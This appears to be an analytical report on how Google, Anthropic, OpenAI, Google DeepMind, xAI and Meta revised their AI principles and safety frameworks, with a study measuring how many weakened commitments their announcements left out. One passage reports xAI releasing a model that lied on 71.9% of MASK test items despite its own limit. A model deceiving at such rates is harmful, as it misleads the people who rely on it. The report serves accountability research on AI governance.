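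Other critics focused on the wording that replaced the list. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), called it an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". Human Rights Watch, in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), objected that Google did not explain how its products would "align with" human rights, and argued that voluntary guidelines were no substitute for law. It acknowledged that it was unclear how far Google had followed the old principles, but noted that workers had been able to cite them when objecting to a project. An employee who wants to stop a weapons contract now has to argue that its risks outweigh its benefits, which is much harder than showing that the contract is for a weapon.

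Former and current Google employees criticized the deletion. Margaret Mitchell, who once co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Love and colleagues that it was "erasing the work" of many people at the company. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who had spent five years putting the principles into practice at Google's cloud business, said, "The last bastion is gone," according to VentureBeat. Parul Koul, a current employee and the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that Google had dropped the commitment without input from employees or the public, Common Dreams reported.

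### The contracts that followed

By April 2025 Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, according to Perrigo. Part of this business began before Google deleted the pledge, so the deletion can't have made it possible. The larger change came in 2026.

Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave an insider's account in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). He first objected to Google's work for the Department of Homeland Security, which had listed Google as a supplier of generative AI in an inventory of AI uses posted in January. In February he turned his attention to Google's work for the Pentagon, after reading reports that Google had already agreed to "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work and was close to a deal for classified work. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief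 scientist, to stop any deal that crossed "basic red lines". Turner also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nobody acted on it before Google signed the deal.

Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Google announced the classified contract in April. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A BBC investigation, summarised in Chinese in 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), reported some of the terms. The military may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and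 control.

Turner describes the same contract as having no restrictions against "killer robots" or mass surveillance by AI. That is too strong if the BBC's account is right, but his reading is understandable. The condition allows autonomous weapons as long as the oversight is "appropriate", a word also used in Google's 2025 principles. Google's 2018 list ruled out designing or deploying AI for such a weapon, however closely people supervised it.

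Several employees left over the military work. Collins (2026), in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*, reported that a director left in June. Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its AI. Liguori, who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, said the military contracts had made her doubt that the company was faithful to its stated values. She spoke out despite a contract that, as she understood it, barred her from criticising Google for life. Breese credits her with helping to force the company to reverse course on gagging former staff.

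Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes compliance with its AI principles. That is probably true, but Google kept the principles' name when it changed their contents, so someone who remembers the 2018 version will hear an assurance that Google does not build weapons. A year after Google dropped the weapons exclusion, even Turner, who followed the subject closely, wrote that he had wanted Google DeepMind to maintain its "existing commitment against supporting killer robots". He may have meant the promise of human oversight. Turner also reports that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed".

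### Google's description a year later

In February 2026, Richardson wrote in the foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026) that the AI principles still guided the company's work and that Google had updated them the previous year "to reflect our latest understanding" of the opportunities and risks of "this platform shift". Her explanation was thinner than the one Manyika and Hassabis gave at the time of the update, which mentioned national security and geopolitical competition. Richardson attributed the revision to technology alone and did not mention weapons, surveillance or the list of excluded applications. The report also calls the principles Google's "north star standards", as PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* noted.

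## How have companies explained changes to their safety frameworks?

Safety frameworks are longer and more technical than AI principles, and few people compare two versions line by line. Most readers learn about a revision from the company's explanation, if there is one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published explanations of the revisions described here, while xAI published none. Meta listed its changes when it issued a new version in 2026, but not when it replaced a file a year earlier.

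### Anthropic narrows its pause

In September 2023 Anthropic sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. A model with more dangerous abilities belonged to a higher level and needed stronger safeguards. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build them before it could comply with the safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government policy, called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's framework.

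Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024, added a section on what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the next level up, before they were ready. Anthropic would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve substitutes that were quicker to set up but gave the same assurance. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

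Suppose tests show a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the planned filters will take three months to build. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would have held the model back for three months. Under version 2.0, it could release the model at once with a cruder filter that refused nearly every question about biology, as long as the two executives judged that filter equally protective.

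Zhu compares the two passages and found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The comparison makes the change look somewhat larger than it was. The same section of version 2.0 includes a narrower pause. If a model needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training any new model at least as capable until that security was in place. Anthropic would also "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. The company could still have to pause, but it had more ways to avoid doing so.

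Anthropic's detailed changelog for version 2.0 lists eleven changes, including several that critics could hold against the company, such as longer intervals between evaluations. It does not list the change to the commitment to pause. In the accompanying blog post, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote, "As before, we maintain our core commitment", which it described as not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards. That is a fair description of the policy's aim, but it assured readers that the central promise was unchanged when Anthropic had just rewritten what it would do if the safeguards were late.

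Anthropic also changed a footnote about its rivals. In version 1.0, it refused to lower its standards because of other companies' models, since that could cause a "race to the bottom". If other models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in version 2.0 is much more permissive. If any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Neither the changelog nor the blog post mentions this footnote, which became important to Anthropic's defence in 2026.

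### OpenAI lists one concession and leaves out others

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as knowledge of biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI announced the revision in a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and promised "a sharper focus", "stronger requirements" and "clearer operational guidance". An appendix to the new framework lists twelve changes.

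In the eleventh item, OpenAI discloses that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company repeated this in its blog post and set four conditions, which *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks really had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". If OpenAI keeps its promise to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, nobody should have to learn of one from a reporter.

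Because OpenAI had stated the concession, people could debate it immediately. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism and that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on existential risks, responded in a statement. The Decoder also reported the clause and its condition that overall risk must not increase.

OpenAI, by contrast, did not tell readers about a change to its promise on outside testing. In the beta version, it had said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, so that outsiders could test its models in more depth. Zhu found only a weaker counterpart in version 2, a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the twelve items or in the blog post. A university laboratory or government testing body that had planned around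 the old promise would not have learned from either that outside testing now depended on OpenAI's judgment.

The changelog's other omission is a new footnote about models derived from an existing one. A company can distil a model by training a smaller one to imitate it, fine-tune it by training it further for a particular purpose, or quantise it by storing its numbers less precisely. According to the footnote, these derived models will not ordinarily need additional safety measures if the original was below the High threshold, the lower of the framework's two danger levels.

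The footnote is sensible for quantised models, since a compressed copy can rarely do more than the original. Fine-tuning is riskier because its purpose is often to teach a model something new. Anthropic's 2023 policy classed a model as dangerous if further training, costing less than 1% of the original training, could bring out a dangerous ability. OpenAI's use of "ordinarily" allows the company to be stricter when a derived model looks risky, but does not require it.

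Some readers noticed the gaps at the time. In his newsletter analysis *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz told readers not to rely on the appendix as a changelog because it was incomplete. His warning helped only people who read the newsletter. Anyone else who saw twelve numbered changes, including one unflattering to OpenAI, had good reason to think the company had listed everything important.

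### Google DeepMind "sharpens" a threshold

Google DeepMind's framework sets what it calls critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. One of these thresholds is about models that speed up AI research itself. Zhu quotes both versions of its definition:

| | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" |
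| Resulting progress | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

In its blog post about version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions of these levels. That word is misleading for this level, because the company removed a number and a range of dates from the definition.

The missing dates matter more than the missing "2x", which a defender of Google DeepMind could say was only ever an example. Zhu does not count a change to a mere example as material, so removing the number might not matter by itself. But suppose AI progress ran at a steady pace until 2024 and at twice that pace in 2026, because models were doing much of the research. Progress would clearly have accelerated compared with 2020 to 2024, but whether it had accelerated compared with "historical rates" would depend on which years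 count as history, and Google DeepMind can choose them.

The new definition also drops the word "can". The old one covered any model able to double the pace of research, even if nobody had used it that way, but the new one requires that somebody has used the model and that progress has sped up. This is arguably a bigger change than the loss of the number, since a threshold is supposed to trigger precautions before the danger arrives. The change could be defended as a kind of sharpening, because it is easier to observe that progress has sped up than to predict that it would, but if that was the reason, Google DeepMind could have explained it in a sentence.

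Google DeepMind made other changes in the same revision. Version 2.0 said that a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release, "will be updated through red-teaming", or deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. Version 3.0 said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", and it allows the company, when deciding whether to deploy a model, to consider how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose. According to Zhu's coding, a reader of the blog post would not have learned that any of these commitments had become weaker.

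### xAI's unexplained revisions and Meta's replaced file

Zhu found no explanation for four xAI revisions made between February 2025 and June 2026. In August 2025 xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a promise to deploy a system only if the system's "dishonesty rate" on a test called MASK was below one in two. Until then, it had also planned to add limits based on other tests. It now applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria", with a safety margin, to each risk it has identified.

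The old limit was weak, since a model that lied 49 times out of 100 would have passed, but an outsider with access to the model could check whether the model met it. Readers can't tell whether the new wording is stricter or looser in practice. European AI law uses the term "systemic risk", so xAI may have been adapting its framework to new rules, but it gave no explanation for the change.

Zhu found that xAI also strengthened some commitments in the same revisions, and it did not publicize those changes either, so we cannot assume that it stayed silent to hide bad news. Readers have to obtain and compare both versions to find any change, good or bad.

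Meta made changes even harder for readers to track in March 2025, when it replaced its file with one that kept the old version number but no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones. The first file committed Meta to assessing the risks of a model exactly as capable as the best rival model, but the second did not. This matters most for a developer slightly behind its competitors, because it would have had nothing to assess under the second file unless it overtook them.

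Zhu also found that the second file changed the condition under which Meta would withhold a model, from giving significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome" to giving significant help towards "a threat scenario". Most of the other edits were trivial, such as American spellings, which suggests that somebody was tidying the document and saw no need for a new version number. That would explain why Meta didn't announce the edits, but tidying a document does not usually change which models it covers.

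Meta was far more open in April 2026, when it issued version 2 and noted in the changelog that it might now deploy high-risk models with mitigations. The corresponding clause requires "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations can withstand deliberate attacks and reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower. Meta was evidently willing to report a weaker commitment when it published a formal new version.

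### Anthropic argues for giving up its pause

In February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and defended at length its decision to loosen its best-known commitment. The previous version, 2.2, still contained the promise to reduce interim risk promptly and the narrower pause on training. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

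Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic believes it has a clear lead, and the duty to delay ends as soon as it stops believing this. The second is when every competitor with a highly capable model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay. Anthropic would therefore usually have no duty to wait if a careless competitor had an equally powerful model.

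Anthropic announced this change, though not always plainly. The policy's introduction describes it as a change from the previous version and discusses what might happen if one developer paused while others carried on. The blog post explains why Anthropic wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments", but does not use the word "pause". The plainest description appeared in the press, where Firstpost, citing a statement to Business Insider, reported that Anthropic had confirmed it was dropping its promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models.

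Those words come from version 1.0, which Anthropic had replaced sixteen months earlier. Reports that the company dropped a pause commitment in 2026 were right in substance, because the narrower commitment had survived until then. But people were still describing Anthropic's promise in the old wording, which suggests that few had noticed the 2024 revision.

### The reasons for version 3.0

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense under current competitive conditions, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that such commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

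In its policy document, Anthropic argues at greater length that the danger to the world depends on all the leading developers, while its old policy dealt only with its own share. If one careful company kept its promise to stop development, the least careful ones would determine the pace. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. The world could end up less safe as a result.

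In its blog post Anthropic added three practical difficulties. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political mood had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for future models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

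Anthropic also said that it had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so it could have defined them in a way that made compliance easy. Outsiders might then have seen no broken promise. The company wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and that it preferred to acknowledge the problem before reaching those levels.

Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite in his personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he expected people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He judged the old policy partly by what it had made the company do. He thought its clearest success was making models harder to trick into helping with certain dangerous tasks, while its effect on information security had been less consistent. A duty to stop when a model crosses a threshold can also distort testing, because it gives the company's staff a reason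 not to conclude that the model has crossed it. The ambiguous test results that Anthropic described would strengthen that temptation.

Karnofsky said Anthropic had always flagged an exception for situations in which other developers did not keep to similar commitments. The emergency clause in version 1.0 fits that description poorly, because it was about a reckless actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The footnote in version 2.0 fits it well, but Anthropic added that footnote without mentioning it in its changelog or blog post. Someone who read the policy in 2023 and then followed only Anthropic's announcements would not have known about the broader exception.

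### The critics' replies

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's argument, because rivals could copy its retreat. The company had wanted its policy to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copied its safeguards, and by its own account this partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months.

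Others objected that employees had presented the policy as firmer than it was. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the discussion site LessWrong recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic staff had called the policy an explicit commitment, and that they had said the commenter should hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks had seemed consistent over time. Another reply disputed that exception, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. These are one side's recollections of private conversations, but they fit the way Anthropic had singled out the pause in 2023.

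The LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, as writing that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to notice that he had been right to call the policy empty, and a commenter asked where he had done so beforehand.

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic rejected the idea that other companies' dangerous models could excuse its own, because every company could use the same excuse. In 2026 it largely accepted the reasoning it had rejected, and this is the hardest objection for it to answer. Anthropic can reply that circumstances have changed, since it had hoped that governments would act by the time the risks became serious. But the promise to pause was most valuable in the circumstances that Anthropic now gives as reasons for dropping it, because a voluntary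 promise would hardly matter if regulators were strict and rivals were careful.

Whether Anthropic or its critics are right depends on what a pause by one leading company would achieve. Anthropic is probably right if competitors would simply take that company's customers and staff, while the critics probably are if the pause would shock governments into acting. Nobody has good evidence on this because, as Anthropic acknowledged, no developer had yet paused while others pressed ahead. Anthropic's disappointment with politics is based on governments' lack of alarm at thresholds and test results, and a company halting its most profitable work could be a much stronger signal.

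Anthropic was not alone in loosening its commitments because of competitors. Three leading developers now make some allowance for less careful rivals, and they differed in how clearly they announced it:

| Framework | Effect of a less careful competitor | Did the company's account identify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | None, except in an extreme emergency | First version, so nothing to announce |
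| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards | No |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under four conditions | Yes |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | The risk a model adds to competitors' models may inform deployment | No, by Zhu's coding |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic usually has no duty to delay | Yes |

### What Anthropic's long explanation left out

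Anthropic was open about the pause, but not about every change in version 3.0. In the previous version, it committed to keeping a list of worrying capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which it had not yet set a threshold. Zhu found no equivalent in the new version and no mention of the removal in Anthropic's account. The list was meant for dangers that Anthropic did not yet understand well, and it seems more useful given Anthropic's complaint in the blog post that thresholds had proved ambiguous.

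Anthropic also removed its detailed plans for security audits from the policy. It had expected these audits to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample tests of its security controls, and attacks by "industry-renowned" experts. The closest text is now in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, where Anthropic promises more generally that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". In the blog post, Anthropic mentions this framework only as an example of how it meets new transparency laws and doesn't tell readers to look there for the audits.

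A third change was easier to spot, though Anthropic still didn't disclose it fully. Anthropic used to require a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which it defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. It also required an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months and discusses significantly more capable models when it releases them. The blog post announced the new schedule but didn't mention the end of the fourfold trigger, so a reader could reasonably have thought that the reports were added to the old assessments.

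Anthropic's policy commits the company to recording the differences between versions in the changelog at the end of the document. The entry for version 2.0 was more than a page long. For version 3.0, the policy's largest revision, Anthropic described the update as "a comprehensive rewrite" and linked to the blog post.

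## How much change do companies' own accounts leave out?

A handful of omissions could be rare lapses in otherwise thorough accounts. To find out how common omissions are, Zhu compared successive versions of the safety frameworks commitment by commitment and checked each change against what the company had published about it. The study does not cover usage policies or AI principles, so we can't use its figures to judge how often companies leave out changes like OpenAI's in 2024 or Google's in 2025.

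### Tracing 710 commitments

The study covers the twelve developers that published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhu collected 43 versions of these frameworks, including files that a company had replaced without changing the version label. Five developers had never issued a second labelled version. The other seven had made nineteen revisions between them, and Zhu traced twelve of these in detail. Most of the rest were Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, which automatically shows every change.

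A commitment here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, with wording as firm as "must" or as loose as "may". Present-tense descriptions count as firm commitments, so "we test every model before release" has the same force as "we will test". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu then searched the new version for commitments that were not in the old one. This produced 710 entries.

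The results include only material changes, which alter a commitment's substance and not just its wording. If a change made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

Where the company had published a revision account, each material change received one of three labels:

- **Announced:** the account tells readers that this commitment changed and in which direction. Naming a recognisable group of commitments and saying which way they moved is enough.
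- **Partially announced:** the account names the commitment or its group, but not the direction or substance of the change.
- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all.

There are two versions of the silent revision rate, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a vague mention counts as notice:

Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

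For example, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, from version 2.2 to 3.0, contained 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partially announced 31 and did not identify 27. The strict rate is therefore (27 + 31) ÷ 86 = 0.67, and the lenient rate is 27 ÷ 86 = 0.31.

Anthropic's removal of its list of worrying capabilities is one of the 27 silent changes. The end of the fourfold "effective compute" trigger counts as partially announced, because Anthropic mentioned only the new schedule. More surprisingly, Zhu counts the removal of a promise to delete a model's weights as announced. Anthropic's blog post did not mention deleting weights, but it said the company was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments", and Zhu decided that this covered the removal. So even under the strict rate, companies get credit for quite general statements.

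### Results for eight revisions

Eight of the twelve traced revisions came with an account from the company. The other four were xAI's.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
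| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Overall, the companies clearly announced 36% of their material changes, mentioned another 34% vaguely and left out 30%. The strict rate, which counts vague mentions as omissions, is therefore 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient rate, which does not, is 30% (26% to 35%). These intervals are probably too narrow because the formula treats every change as independent, while all the changes in one revision are covered by the same account, often written by the same few people.

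Combining each company's revisions gives strict rates from 57% for OpenAI to 86% for Microsoft. These rates are a poor basis for ranking the companies, since even the plausible ranges for these two overlap. Microsoft made only 21 material changes, so its true rate could plausibly be from 65% to 95%. OpenAI's could be from 42% to 71%. The figure for Naver, a South Korean internet company, is also uncertain because its 2024 framework is public only as a summary in English, which makes some old commitments look new.

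The pooled figures leave out 88 material changes that xAI made without publishing any account of them. Counting those as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71%. The figures also leave out Anthropic's redlined revisions, which would lower the rate, but perhaps not by much, since the one Zhu traced as a check had only five material changes.

### Are companies quieter about weaker promises?

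Excluding new commitments, the twelve revisions contained 306 material changes, and 230 of them (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out, and it is 70% if mixed changes are excluded.

The 75% figure for changes that weakened companies' frameworks leaves out the 173 commitments they added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all material changes weakened a commitment. But the 75% figure is more relevant to someone who relied on an existing promise. For example, a laboratory that had counted on outside testing gains little from a new commitment about risk reports.

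Companies were also less clear about the changes that loosened a commitment. These are the figures for the eight revisions with an account:

| | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 187 | 54 |
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partially announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |
| Strict rate | 70% | 52% |
| Lenient rate | 33% | 30% |

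On the strict measure, the gap is 18 percentage points. Using a test that treats all 241 changes as independent, Zhu calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Zhu warns elsewhere that this test overstates precision because changes cluster within revisions.

Comparing the two groups within each revision gives better evidence. Weakenings had the higher strict rate in seven of the eight revisions. If direction made no difference and each revision were a coin toss, weakenings would have the higher rate in seven or more about 3.5% of the time. But some of these comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI strengthened only two commitments, and Anthropic strengthened four in version 3.0, where the rates were 77% for weakenings and 75% for strengthenings. The exception was Anthropic's first revision, which left 60% of strengthenings without a clear announcement,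 compared with 45% of weakenings. Anthropic also rewrote its promise to pause in that revision without telling readers, so a company's most striking omission can be untypical of the rest of its account.

On the lenient measure, the gap nearly disappears. Companies failed to mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that chance could easily explain. When they did mention a change, they made its direction clear for 26 of 38 strengthenings but only 57 of 126 weakenings. Microsoft's "adjusting" and Google DeepMind's "sharpened", for example, indicate a change without showing that a commitment became looser. The evidence therefore supports the claim that companies describe bad news less plainly than good news, but not the stronger claim that they leave out bad news more often.

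### How reliable are the figures?

Zhu is the study's only author and the only person who coded the data. A Claude model produced the first set of labels. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and checked a sample of 45 from the rest, which led to one correction. The same model later repeated the labelling three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing labels. Finally, two other Claude models labelled a sample of 50 entries.

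Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between people working independently, because related models may share blind spots. Zhu, whose hypothesis was being tested, also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. There is no obvious sign that the Anthropic models used as judges favoured Anthropic, whose combined strict rate of 62% is close to the average.

To measure agreement, Zhu used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

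alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On whether a change was material, the two additional models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's labels. On whether a company had announced it, they scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. They disagreed with Zhu in 24% of cases, while chance alone would have produced disagreement in roughly 60%, which gives a score of 1 − 0.24/0.60 = 0.60.

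The strict rate is fairly robust despite this. On the same sample, it was 52% and 55% under the two models' labels, compared with 58% under Zhu's. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain because it depends on whether changes were announced or only partially announced, which is what most of the disagreements were about. The difference remained after the re-examination, before which the figures were 75% and 50%.

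The lenient rate is the less reliable of the two headline figures. It fell from 53% to 30% after the re-examination, mainly because Zhu moved dozens of changes from silent to partially announced. Zhu had changed the reading of how specific a mention has to be, while the companies' documents stayed the same. These corrections made the companies look better, which counts against the suspicion that Zhu was adjusting the labels to fit the hypothesis.

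The results also depend on whether changes are counted by commitment or by section. Suppose a company loosens three promises in its section on outside testing and announces only one of them. Two of the three changes are silent if each commitment is counted separately. If the section is counted as a whole, nothing is silent, because the company has told readers that its rules on outside testing became looser. When Zhu counted by this section rule, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49% and the lenient rate from 30% to 20%. If a section counts as silent when the company failed to announce more than half of the changes in it, the strict rate is 58%. Counting by commitment makes more sense for someone who relies on a particular promise, while counting by section suits someone who only needs to know which parts to reread.

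The silent revision rate also gives every material change the same weight. Anthropic's decision to give up its unilateral pause counts the same as Microsoft's decision to hold a discussion once a year instead of twice. A company could announce its most important change prominently and still have a high rate because it left out many small ones. This is partly what happened with Anthropic's version 3.0.

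There is also no comparison industry, so we don't know whether 64% is unusually high. Banks and airlines might do no better when they revise their own rules. The closest precedent Zhu cites is a study of more than a million privacy policies, but it lacked the comparison with companies' own accounts that Zhu added. The figures show that readers of these accounts miss a lot, but someone would need to do the same study of another industry to show that AI companies are worse than others.

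A low rate would not prove that a company keeps its promises, either. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* uses The Midas Project's log to distinguish companies that change their rules from those that evade or ignore them. In August 2025 xAI adopted its rule against deploying a model that lied at least half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit did not apply because the model was built for coding. Even a perfect changelog would not have recorded that decision, because xAI had not edited the rule.

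### Oversight or display?

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. In a large organisation, specialists see only their own part of the work, so nobody sees how small departures add up. A safety framework might go through security engineers, lawyers and policy staff, each of whom alters a few sentences. Whoever writes the changelog then records the changes the company intended, theme by theme, and never learns about the rest. This would explain why companies so often name a group of commitments without listing the individual changes.

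The other explanation is that organisations present themselves to outsiders differently from how they act. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described this in the 1970s, and Nils Brunsson later called it organised hypocrisy. Such a company will draw attention to a new safeguard and say less about a duty it has loosened. Zhu argues that only this explanation fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings, since specialists working in isolation should overlook both equally.

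That argument is incomplete, because editing can weaken a commitment by accident much more easily than it can strengthen one. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework listed what the company would draw on when monitoring a released model, including misuse incidents and the results of continued testing. Version 3.0 refers only to "post-market monitoring". An editor who wanted a shorter document could have made that cut without meaning to drop any duty, and would then have had no reason to report it. An editor is unlikely to add a stricter testing requirement by accident. If many weakenings are side effects of tidying and most strengthenings are deliberate, ordinary oversights could produce the same gap.

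The lenient figures fit a mixture of the two explanations, oversight and display. Companies omitted weakenings and strengthenings at nearly the same rate, which is consistent with complete omissions being mostly oversights. But among the changes they mentioned, they described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings. That looks more like display, since the writer evidently knew that something in that area had changed.

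Even that would not show that anyone meant to mislead. Zhu points out that the people who write changelogs may just support the new tools. An employee who has spent months designing a risk report will naturally describe it in detail and give one line to whatever it replaced. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside a company, such as a draft changelog that shows somebody deleted an unwelcome item.

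### Other evidence of weaker commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management. The scores range from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions. In its February 2025 draft, xAI had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind merged two thresholds for cyberattacks into one and replaced specific descriptions of dangerous biological and chemical capabilities with a more general phrase about "uplift in reference scenarios". Several of the two companies' scores fell as a result.

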